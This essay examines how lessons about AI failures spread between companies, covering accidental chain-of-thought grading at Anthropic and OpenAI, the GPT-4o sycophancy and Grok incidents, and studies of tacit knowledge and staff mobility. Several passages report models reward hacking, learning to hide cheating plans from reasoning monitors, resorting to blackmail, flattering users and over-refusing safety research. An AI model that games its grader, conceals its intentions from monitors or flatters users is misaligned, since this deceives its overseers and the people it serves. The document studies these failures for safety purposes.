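# How practical knowledge of AI failure modes spreads between organizations

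## What has to travel for a lesson about an AI failure to be useful

Practical knowledge of AI failure modes means knowing the recurring ways in which AI systems, or the processes that train and test them, go wrong, and how to catch and repair the faults. Companies that build large AI models train them in similar ways, so a fault that one company finds may be present but unnoticed in another's systems. The other company can hear of it through channels such as staff who change jobs, published reports, incident databases, filings with governments, outside testers and talk between acquaintances. Hearing of it is often not enough. Sociologists and management researchers have found over decades of study that much know-how is lost as it passes between laboratories and between parts of a firm.

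In April 2026, Anthropic reported a bug in how it had trained Claude Mythos Preview. Part of the training was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The model writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought (CoT), before it answers. Anthropic meant to hide this reasoning from the scoring program, but the program could read it in about 8% of training episodes. OpenAI had made the same mistake in some of its runs, according to a commentary by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

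Developers hide a model's reasoning because training shapes whatever it scores. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* compares the chain of thought to a private space where a model can think anything without punishment. If the scoring punishes bad thoughts, the model may stop writing them down but still act on them, and people who read the reasoning for signs of trouble lose their evidence. That evidence can be very plain. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reproduces reasoning in which OpenAI models decided to cheat during training by reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. In one passage, the model wrote that it could make a checking function "always return true".

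Reward hacking is one kind of alignment failure, which means that a model pursues something its developers did not intend, or that training pushes it to do so. Companies define such failures differently. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi (2026) quotes a narrower definition that Anthropic adopted in August 2026. It counts a computation inside the model as misaligned if the computation does or could influence the output and a fully informed and reasonable person would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave). Under that definition, a scoring bug is a fault in the process and becomes misalignment only if it changes how the model computes. An engineer at another company who looked only for misbehaving models would not check the scoring code.

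To use the lesson, another developer would need roughly five things: the symptom, the cause, a test that detects the fault, a fix, and the conditions under which it occurs. Anthropic's passage on the bug covers some of these. The conditions are fairly clear, since the leak occurred in three areas of training: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering environments. Anthropic describes the cause as "a technical error" and adds little more. The symptom is hard to notice because nothing crashes and the model still learns. The same error had already affected two earlier models, and Anthropic could not tell how far it had changed the final model's reasoning. The passage includes no test or fix, and a footnote marks material that Anthropic removed to protect its intellectual property.

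Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, written outside Anthropic, offers two tests for whether a model's reasoning is leaking to the program that scores it. In one, a person reads 100 random samples of exactly what the scoring program received. In the other, engineers change only the reasoning in a recorded episode and see whether the score changes. Redwood estimated that noticing the bug would take a few person-hours, and that a process to catch faulty environments before training would take a couple of person-weeks. The first test can miss rare leaks. If 8% of episodes leak, 100 random samples will almost certainly include one, but Redwood also described an earlier, separate leak at Anthropic that touched fewer than 0.01% of samples, which the same audit would have had at most about a 1% chance of catching. Redwood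 added that the audit works only if somebody has told the inspector that the reasoning is not supposed to be there.

Describing a symptom without its cause can lead the receiver to the wrong fix. Anthropic found that one of its models was refusing too many requests about AI safety research. Its engineers traced the refusals to an imbalance between training datasets, which had taught the model to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. They corrected the imbalance without the obvious remedy of adding safety research data. Sharing the fix also helps, because some fixes take a long time to rediscover. Anthropic spent several months on remedies for a group of behaviors in which models resorted to blackmail. A detection test is more useful when it comes with a list of what it misses. When Anthropic tried its training monitor on realistic reward hacks, the monitor caught about 90%, and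 the misses included hacks in which the model completed only the part of a task that would be graded. A company that copied the monitor without that list would trust it too much.

### Tacit knowledge and the laser laboratories

Even a written account with all five parts may leave something out, because people know more about their work than they write down. The know-how they use but have not written down, and perhaps cannot fully write down, is called tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2001) credits the physical chemist Michael Polanyi with introducing the idea that scientists have it. Collins's example is a measurement of the quality of sapphire crystals, which Russian scientists made some twenty years before anyone in the West managed to repeat it, in the summer of 1999. He attributed at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge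 that had not reached the West.

In an earlier study, *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory, which he called Origin, got the first one working in 1968 and announced it two years later, when the secrecy rules lapsed. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, by asking at each for the names of others. He also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations, but found no others. He interviewed the British scientists at length, toured their laboratories, and later held interviews at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. Success was unusually easy to measure because a laser either worked or did not.

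Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken in people from one. Of the twelve transfers he mapped, four involved somebody moving for a long stay. Not everyone could pass the knowledge on. Two of his interviewees had tried to learn from a person who knew all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

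Part of the explanation is that authors held things back. A scientist at Origin told Collins that what one publishes is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which worked well because newcomers did not know what to ask. Competition explains much of this secrecy. The one British laboratory that helped everybody was far enough ahead to have little to fear from the rest.

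Even the builders did not know which details mattered. One source laboratory handed over equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A laboratory that took this seriously found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory roughed out the shape with templates and a file, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both versions worked. Collins put the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000.

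In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave a smaller example. A physicist who had seen the laser would build a frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. A physicist with only the circuit diagram, which contained no mistake, would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench, and the connecting lead would then be too long for the laser to work. More detail helps but still leaves things out. When one unusually thorough article appeared, with scale drawings and part numbers, an American laboratory first telephoned its authors to ask whether the tolerances were right, and came away with a different material for the electrodes.

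How much of this applies to AI is open to argument. Collins himself warned that his case suited his thesis unusually well, because the field was new and the knowledge sat in physical apparatus. Unlike a laser, a test script can be copied exactly, and a developer that published one for the chain-of-thought bug would spare others much guesswork. Still, a script written for one company's training system may not run on another's, and deciding which environments to suspect takes experience. Some of that experience may be held by groups rather than by any one person. In his 2010 book, which Taber reviewed, Collins argued that a large share of tacit knowledge is of this kind, so an individual can draw on it within the group but can't take all of it elsewhere.

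### What the receiver already knows

The receiving organization also needs what the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal described in 1990 as absorptive capacity, the ability to see the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. This ability depends largely on what the organization already knows. A developer whose staff never read chains of thought would have trouble seeing why a leak into the scoring code was worth spending time on.

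Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, tested how much this matters compared with other obstacles when a company tries to copy a good practice from one of its units to another. He collected 271 questionnaires on 122 transfers of 38 practices at eight firms, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. For each transfer, he sent questionnaires to the unit that had the practice, the unit that wanted it and a third party who had observed the transfer. He then looked for the weighted combination of nine possible barriers that best tracked the difficulties people reported.

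The receiving unit's lack of absorptive capacity had the largest weight, at 0.53. Causal ambiguity, which means that nobody can tell why the practice works, even afterwards, had a weight of 0.34. A distant or laborious relationship between the two units had nearly the same weight, 0.33. Managers tend to blame motivation, such as jealousy between divisions, poor incentives, or contempt for anything "not invented here", but lack of motivation had a weight of only 0.18 for the receiver and 0.05 for the source.

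Because of missing answers, Szulanski's main analysis used only 87 of the questionnaires, though a second run with 142 ranked the same three barriers highest. The data show only correlation. He also acknowledged that the study missed most abandoned transfers. This matters for the finding about motivation, because a unit that flatly refused to share would probably not have produced a transfer to ask about. Collins studied laboratories that competed for prestige and grants, and found that they held back a great deal. The two studies are broadly consistent if motivation determines whether a transfer starts and knowledge determines how hard it is after that. Rival AI developers probably face both obstacles in full.

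Trouble within a single firm also occurs in AI. The leak that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples occurred in the training of Claude Opus 4.6, and the larger leak affected both that model and its successor. Redwood Research speculated that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking them all for this mistake.

### Five steps from one organization to another

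For a lesson to spread, somebody must notice and record the failure, the organization must release the record, the right person elsewhere must receive it, and that person's organization must act on it. The table applies these steps to the scoring bug and gives each an invented probability of success, assuming the earlier steps succeeded.

| Step | What it means for the scoring bug | Invented chance |
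|---|---|---|
| Notice | An engineer sees that the scoring program receives the reasoning | 0.8 |
| Record | Someone writes down the cause and a test for it | 0.5 |
| Release | Managers and lawyers let the account out | 0.3 |
| Receive | An engineer responsible for scoring code elsewhere reads it | 0.5 |
| Act | That engineer's company checks its own runs and repairs them | 0.5 |

The chance that the lesson arrives and gets used is the product of the chances at each step, 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 3%, even though no single step has less than a 30% chance of success. Tripling the chance of release, from 0.3 to 0.9, would triple the result to 9%. Perfect noticing would raise it only to 3.75%, because the chance of noticing is already 0.8. Effort therefore helps most where the chance is lowest and there is room to raise it, which in this example is release.

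The steps also affect one another. Suppose a company triples its releases by cutting the details its lawyers dislike, and the less detailed accounts halve the chance that a reader acts on them. The result is then 4.5%, half of what the simple calculation gave. Multiplying the probabilities also leaves out time, so a lesson that takes twenty years, as the sapphire measurement did, counts as a success.

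Adding channels helps less when they share steps. If ten independent channels each had a 3% chance of passing on a lesson, at least one would succeed about 26% of the time. But a published report, a database entry and a government filing all depend on the same engineer noticing the same bug, and often on the same lawyer agreeing to release it. If all ten channels share the first three steps, and a lesson gets through those steps 12% of the time, the chance that at least one channel succeeds falls to about 11%, and adding more channels can't raise it above 12%. A channel that bypasses a shared step, such as an engineer who changes jobs and remembers the bug, can therefore be more useful than several that need the same lawyer's approval.

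### Spread and independent discovery

Two organizations can learn the same lesson independently, and counting such cases as spread overestimates how well the channels between them work. Collins found a likely case. A British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind Origin with an advanced version of the laser, yet the simpler version that Origin had built first seems never to have occurred to them. If they had been copying Origin, they would probably have known about the simpler version.

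Asking people where they got an idea is a weak test of where it came from. Collins quoted a physicist who said that many of his colleagues forget within six months who suggested an idea to them. He also drew on the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who argued that ideas cross long distances mainly through slight acquaintances, whom people are least likely to mention on a questionnaire. Collins got better evidence from the lasers themselves, which differed visibly in design between laboratories. He used those differences to probe what each laboratory had learned from whom.

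Dates, documents and odd details can help show whether a lesson about an AI failure spread between organizations. An internal ticket that cites another company's report and was opened the week after it came out is good evidence that the lesson spread, but a repair already under way before the report appeared is good evidence that it didn't. A shared quirk, such as a test with the same arbitrary threshold, is stronger evidence than a shared conclusion, because two competent teams could reach the same conclusion separately. Mixed cases will be common. For example, a company may have suspected a fault for months but prioritized it only after a rival disclosed the same problem, in which case it learned from the rival that the fault was urgent.

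The record sometimes shows what prompted an organization to look for a failure. According to Zvi, AI under test at Anthropic had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and the company did not notice until events at OpenAI triggered a large-scale retrospective review. It is less clear what prompted OpenAI to look for the chain-of-thought bug. Redwood Research first discussed Anthropic's bug and praised OpenAI for apparently having avoided it. OpenAI then disclosed that it had the bug too, which it had found by building an automated scanner and running it over past training. This sequence is equally consistent with the lesson having spread to OpenAI and with a team there already building the scanner for its own reasons. Redwood Research's later review explains how OpenAI found the bug but not what prompted the search. Knowing when work on the scanner began would largely settle the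 question.

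## Staff who move between companies

An engineer who changes jobs can take a lesson about an AI failure to another company even if nobody has written it down or approved its release. Someone who had helped to trace Anthropic's scoring bug could ask on her first day at a rival whether the scoring program ever receives the model's reasoning, which her new colleagues might never have thought to check. But staff can pass on only what somebody has noticed. OpenAI and Anthropic both had the bug, even though they had hired safety staff from each other before Anthropic reported it in April 2026.

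### What a person carries and what stays behind

An experienced engineer knows which reassuring results to distrust, which fixes her team tried without success, and whom to ask about a strange training run. Little of this gets into reports. Someone who had worked on Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from resorting to blackmail, for instance, could keep another company from repeating the ones that failed.

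The most detailed study of such know-how concerns nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996) draws on interviews with designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American laboratories that design the weapons. The designers predicted explosions with computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines. Even the best programs left out major pieces of physics, and a test within 25% of the predicted yield counted as "pretty good". Designers needed experience to know which parts of a program to trust. One tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and gave up. A newcomer with the right training in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained.

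So few people had this experience that it could be lost as they retired. By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good weapons designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* reported that in 2005 the head of the agency that runs the weapons laboratories told reporters that the people still at work who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment would fit in one bus, and that most of them could "retire tomorrow". MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, anyone who wanted the weapons later would have to reinvent much of the craft.

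The same history has an example of knowledge that arrived with a person. In 1944 the Los Alamos physicists were struggling with implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. Implosion is largely a problem of fluid motion, but they were nuclear physicists, and their work was too formal. A British delegation brought Geoffrey Taylor, who had spent his career on fluids. Most of the simple physical intuitions that helped the group make progress reportedly came from conversations with him.

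A designer who left a weapons laboratory lost access to the kind of group knowledge Collins described. Younger designers had senior ones check their results, and no design went into production without intensive review. Factories sent the laboratories 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon system, asking whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered. An AI engineer who changes companies likewise leaves behind the code, the logs of past training runs, and colleagues who routinely check each other's work. Without the logs, she cannot show her new employer what a past fault looked like, and she has to rebuild her test for it for a system she does not yet know.

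The spread of the bomb between countries offers a rough test of how much experienced people matter, with mixed results. Livermore opened in 1952 with formal access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but few of its staff had designed a weapon. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, partly because it tried a new kind of core instead of copying one that worked, and its first success came only in March 1955. The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs but nobody from Los Alamos, and took four years to build its version, slightly longer than the Americans took to build the original. Britain had several scientists who had worked on the American bomb, but Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* notes that its attempt to copy the bomb also took longer than the original. The British project started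 in 1947 and tested a bomb in 1952, so on these dates its experienced people gave it no advantage over the Soviet project, though Stalin gave his project enormous priority.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledged that the first nuclear tests in other countries all seem to have worked, which is hard to reconcile with a strong claim that only experienced people can pass on the craft. They noted too that some of the designers' testimony came from a campaign against a test ban, so the designers had a reason to stress how much depended on practice.

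### Evidence from semiconductor patents

Economists and management researchers have used patents as a more countable trace of the knowledge that job-changers carry. A patent lists earlier patents that it builds on. If an engineer changes firms and her new firm then cites her old firm's patents more often, she probably brought some knowledge with her.

Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut studied American semiconductor regions in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (1999). They compared how often patents cited earlier ones from the same region with how often patent holders changed employers within it. Knowledge flows were more local in regions where engineers moved more between local firms, most notably Silicon Valley.

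Almeida's thesis, *The localization of technological knowledge in the international semiconductor industry*, used a case-control method. In studies of this type, the researcher pairs each patent that cites an earlier one with a similar patent that does not, then checks whether the citing patents come from the earlier patent's region more often. This corrects for the clustering of chip firms. Almeida also interviewed engineers. He found that knowledge about designing chips spread locally but knowledge about manufacturing them did not.

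Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-hiring*, studied the patents of engineers who left American firms for foreign ones. In their regressions, a hire was more likely to bring knowledge to the new firm when the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already did, when she worked outside its core technology, and when the firm depended less on its own past work. Palomeras and Melero (2010), in *Markets for Inventors*, read this and related work as evidence that hiring is especially useful for exploring distant technology, wherever the engineer comes from.

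This can be reconciled with Szulanski's finding that practices transfer badly to units that lack the background to use them, provided the new hire supplies that background, as Taylor did at Los Alamos. A company with a small safety team might then learn more from one experienced recruit than a company that already employs a hundred such people, if it lets the recruit depart from its usual ways of working. Nobody appears to have tested this for AI.

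Patent citations are weak evidence of how safety knowledge spreads. They can show that a firm used a documented invention, and so that staff moves are associated with some flow of technical ideas. But engineers seldom patent a fix that failed or a habit of checking the scoring code. Patent examiners also add many citations, including to patents the inventor may never have read. Firms often recruit in areas they already plan to enter, so their citations might have risen without the hire. Almeida's result on manufacturing is also ambiguous, because know-how may have stayed inside firms or moved without leaving citations. This ambiguity matters for AI because training a large model has more in common with running a chip factory than with designing a circuit.

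### Flows between AI companies

The best recent figures on AI staff come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 25% of those who left DeepMind in the previous twelve months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In the spring of 2023, DeepMind was hiring about twelve people for each one who left, but by the summer of 2026 it was hiring about two. Meta hired three people for each one who left in 2025.

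An earlier analysis by the venture capital firm SignalFire, reported in Fortune (2025), found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. SignalFire also measured how many employees hired in the past two years were still at the company that hired them. The table combines the two sources.

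| Company | Hires per leaver (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) | Recent hires retained (SignalFire, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |

The ratio of hires to departures partly reflects growth. A company that doubles its staff every year will hire many people for each one it loses, even if its staff leave at the same rate as staff elsewhere. The figures also do not separate safety staff from others, and Zeki leaves out managers and executives.

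There is much less data on xAI and the Chinese laboratories. Nolan gives no figures for xAI and mentions ByteDance only as one of several companies taking a growing share of hires in Asia. Some experience does reach China through individual moves. For example, Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, became Tencent's chief AI scientist in December 2025.

Even when this many people change companies, a particular lesson may spread slowly. Suppose ten engineers understand a bug, each has a 10% chance of leaving within a year, and a quarter of leavers join one particular rival, as a quarter of DeepMind's leavers joined Anthropic. Each engineer then has a 2.5% chance of joining that rival within the year, and the chance that at least one does is about 22%. If a hundred people understand the bug, the chance is 92%. Job changes therefore spread widely shared habits much faster than something a few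 specialists have just learned.

That calculation treats departures as independent, but often they are not. When John Jumper, who led work on the protein-folding system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, two AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him. A group that moves together can bring some of the shared know-how that no member could bring alone.

### Moves by safety leaders

Several well-known safety researchers have changed companies since 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 over safety concerns and joined Anthropic the same month. According to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic*, he planned to work there on scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check), weak-to-strong generalization (training a strong model under the supervision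 of a weaker one), and automated alignment research.

In January 2026 Andrea Vallone moved from OpenAI to Anthropic's alignment team. She had led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to users who become emotionally dependent or show signs of mental distress, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. A few weeks later Dylan Scandinaro left an AI safety job at Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. OpenAI had advertised the post at a base salary of up to $555,000, Tang reported in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*.

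Some staff return to a former employer. Lilian Weng ran safety systems at OpenAI until 2024 and then co-founded the startup Thinking Machines Lab. She left it in July 2026 and was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors (Axios, *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that three other members of the startup's founding team had already returned to OpenAI that January.

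No public account shows that an AI company adopted a specific safety practice, such as a test or a review step, because of someone it hired from another AI company. Leike's case comes fairly close, because he named the research he would pursue and some of it continued his work at OpenAI. But his OpenAI team had published its work on weak-to-strong generalization in December 2023, so Anthropic could have read about it. Similarly, some of the former OpenAI staff who started Anthropic in 2021 had helped develop ways of training language models on human ratings, which Anthropic went on to use, but OpenAI had published that work too.

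The lack of a documented case is only mild evidence that such transfers are rare, because a company that credited a safety check to a rival's former employee would risk legal trouble with the rival.

### What the law lets a leaver take

A non-compete agreement bars someone who leaves a company from working for a rival for a set time. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has refused to enforce nearly all such agreements with employees since 1872, and since 2024 it has also applied the rule to agreements signed in other states. Elsewhere, departing employees may have to wait. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its British staff to paid non-competes of up to a year. A year's delay matters a great deal for knowledge of failure modes, because the rival may train several models with the same fault in the meantime.

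Trade-secret law restricts what departing staff may take with them, including in California. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had recruited xAI staff to obtain secrets about xAI's model, Grok. OpenAI denied this. In a similar case over self-driving cars, Uber settled with Waymo in 2018 by giving it shares then worth about $245 million.

An engineer may take her general skill anywhere. But American law can also protect knowledge of what does not work, which lawyers call negative know-how, because a rival that has it saves the time and money of finding out. A list of failed fixes can count as negative know-how. She is probably safe if she tells her new employer to check what the scoring program receives. Explaining how her old employer's code went wrong would usually be more useful, but it is riskier.

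In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to disparage the company, and to keep the promise secret, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then told former staff that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from the promise unless it was mutual. They still had a duty of confidentiality, so those released could publicly criticize OpenAI's attitude to safety but could not describe a confidential fault in a training run.

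Current employees face the same limit. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired the three in October 2026 after an investigation found that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". One of them, Mikita Balesni, had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the three said he had removed sensitive details before he shared anything. Another, Tomek Korbak, said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in. OpenAI disputed their account and said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns. Whoever is right, other staff now have a reason to say less to outsiders, and the researchers said they feared staff would also say less inside the company.

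### Whether movement drains the companies that lose staff

One objection to relying on staff moves is that they concentrate knowledge in the companies people want to join and drain it from the rest. Figures for DeepMind give this some support. Over twelve months, specialists in language models and in systems that handle several kinds of data made up 19.2% of the people who left but only 15.6% of those who joined. Recruits also come from outside the industry's big companies. Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic from the funder Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

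However, when an engineer leaves, her colleagues keep what they know. When OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026, the company named an interim head and had its safety teams report to a new vice president of research and safety, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Most of the team's knowledge could survive these changes if its members stay and keep working together. The loss is much worse when only a few people understand something, as in the weapons laboratories, or when a company breaks up the team, as OpenAI did with Leike's in 2024.

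Firms can also learn from employees who leave. In *Should auld acquaintance be forgot*, Rafael Corredoira and Lori Rosenkopf found that semiconductor firms became more likely to cite the patents of companies that had hired their engineers. A likely reason is that former colleagues stay in touch. The study used patent citations, so the doubts about using them to track safety knowledge apply here too.

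The objection is more persuasive as a claim that knowledge concentrates than as a claim that it drains away. Lessons can build up in a company that many people join and few leave, because new staff bring what they learned elsewhere. Anthropic came closest to this in 2025, when fewer than five people left for every hundred it hired. Moves like Scandinaro's matter more than their number suggests, because most staff move the other way. A laboratory that rarely hires from the leading companies learns little from staff moves and depends much more on what those companies publish.

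## Published postmortems and system cards

AI companies describe their own failures mainly in postmortems and system cards. A postmortem is a written account of a failure, its causes and the changes that followed. A system card is a document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and known faults. Both reach engineers at laboratories that have never hired anyone from a leading company. But each company decides what to include, knowing that rivals, customers and lawyers will read it.

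The postmortem comes from the software industry, where companies that run online services have long published accounts of their outages. A useful one gives a timeline, the effect on users, the cause, the reason existing checks missed it, the repair, and the changes still planned. The reason the checks missed it can be more useful to an engineer at another company than the cause, because her company probably relies on the same kinds of tests, even though it may never make the same mistake.

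### A flattering chatbot and a hateful one

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the older version, which took about 24 hours.

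OpenAI's first explanation was a short note, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called "relatively thin". On May 2 the company published a much longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which reminded him of "a good outage postmortem".

OpenAI trains each update on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. This update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

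The account is most useful in explaining why nobody stopped the release. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, as people tend to like flattery. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results and launched, a decision it later called wrong.

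A rival's engineer could act on this the same day. She could check whether her company's release tests cover sycophancy, find out how much weight user ratings carry in training, and test the combined update as well as each change. But the account contains no measurements. OpenAI did not publish the weights of the reward signals or a figure for how much more sycophantic the model became, and it did not separate the contributions of the individual changes. It also did not include the new sycophancy test, so she would have to build her own.

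xAI's account of a failure that July has nearly the opposite strengths. Its chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, had praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. Four days later xAI apologized in a series of posts on X. It explained that a software update had brought outdated instructions back into use for about 16 hours. To find the cause, its engineers experimented with changes to the instructions, and they published the lines they held responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, so in a thread full of hate speech it produced more.

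An engineer elsewhere could test those lines in her own chatbot's instructions, which makes this lesson much easier to copy than one about reward signals. But the July account did not explain how the outdated instructions got past review. xAI had promised stricter review of such changes in May 2025, after somebody changed Grok's instructions without approval and Grok raised "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. xAI also maintained that the fault was independent of the underlying language model, but it published no trial of the same instructions on other models, so a reader can't tell how much of the behavior came from the instructions and how much from the model.

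### How aviation investigates accidents

OpenAI and xAI each investigated themselves. By contrast, when an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates, independently of the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator. It can compel people to provide evidence, and takes charge of the wreckage and flight recorders. The manufacturer and the airline contribute technical staff, but the board writes the conclusions. Under international rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

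The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) addresses its recommendations to named organizations, and publishes the status of each one until it closes the file. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can refuse or delay them. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in July 1996, the NTSB recommended within months that airliners keep explosive vapor out of their tanks. The FAA issued a rule only in 2008, but throughout those twelve years anyone could see that the recommendation was still open. OpenAI's list of planned improvements after the GPT-4o failure has no public status record, and most items have no deadline.

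AI developers have one advantage over crash investigators because they can often reproduce the failure. xAI reran Grok with altered instructions, and a developer with enough computing power can retrain a model without the suspected fault.

### How scoring can teach a model to hide its intentions

The fullest public record of a failure mode that recurred across AI companies is about accidentally grading chains of thought. For example, a model asked to make a program pass its tests might write in its reasoning that it will tamper with them. If the grader sees only the finished program and the tampering works, training reinforces both the tampering and the reasoning that led to it. Training doesn't penalize the model for stating its plan, so it creates no pressure to stop stating it.

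Now suppose the grader also reads the reasoning. In this invented example, an honest attempt earns 0.5 on average because the task is hard, an undetected cheat earns 1, and a cheat announced in the reasoning earns 0. Training will favor cheating without mentioning it, because that earns the most.

In March 2025, OpenAI reported an experiment in which it used a second model to monitor the reasoning of a model in training. The monitor was very good at flagging attempts to subvert tests. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the model in training learned to hide its plans and kept cheating.

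A leak does less harm if the leaked reasoning doesn't affect the grader's score. A script that checks whether a spreadsheet cell contains the right number will give the same score whatever the reasoning contains. Anthropic's larger leak occurred in office work, computer use and science tasks, where a script can often check success. But Anthropic acknowledged that in some cases the reasoning also reached preference models, which are trained to score answers as a person would. Such a model could well give a lower score when the reasoning states a plan to cheat.

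### Three leaks at Anthropic

In a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage work at its developer, Anthropic (2025) disclosed that training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. Priorities had been unclear from the start, and the company had no strict policy against such pressure. Its staff had also misunderstood one another about it, and noticed only when METR, which was reviewing the report, asked. Anthropic had moved away from the practice by the time it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and it credited the review with helping to bring about training changes meant to make reasoning easier to monitor. An outsider's question therefore helped change what a developer did, but the exchange took place in private, before anything was published.

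In December 2025 Anthropic added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, clarifying that it had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought. Two months later it reported an exception, the leak that affected fewer than 0.01% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the affected episodes came disproportionately late in training, and all of them involved a simulated user asking for a long report on a topic related to misuse. A grader is especially likely to object to what it reads on such topics, so the small percentage may understate the effect.

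An engineer at another company could easily have missed this disclosure. It is one sentence on page 146 of a document more than 200 pages long, in a section on whether the model hides coded messages in its reasoning. Engineers who maintain scoring code most needed to see it, but they had little reason to read that section.

Days later, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the same model gave a general assurance that the company's training did not directly reward reasoning for looking one way or another. That assurance was wrong because of the larger error, which Anthropic disclosed that April in its report on Mythos Preview and which had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Nothing published shows that Anthropic knew of the larger error when it gave the assurance in February.

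For its review of the February report, METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, as well as answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). But a reviewer who works from a company's documents and answers will rarely find a fault that the company has not noticed. Inspecting what the scoring programs actually received would be the nearest equivalent to an accident investigator reading the flight recorder.

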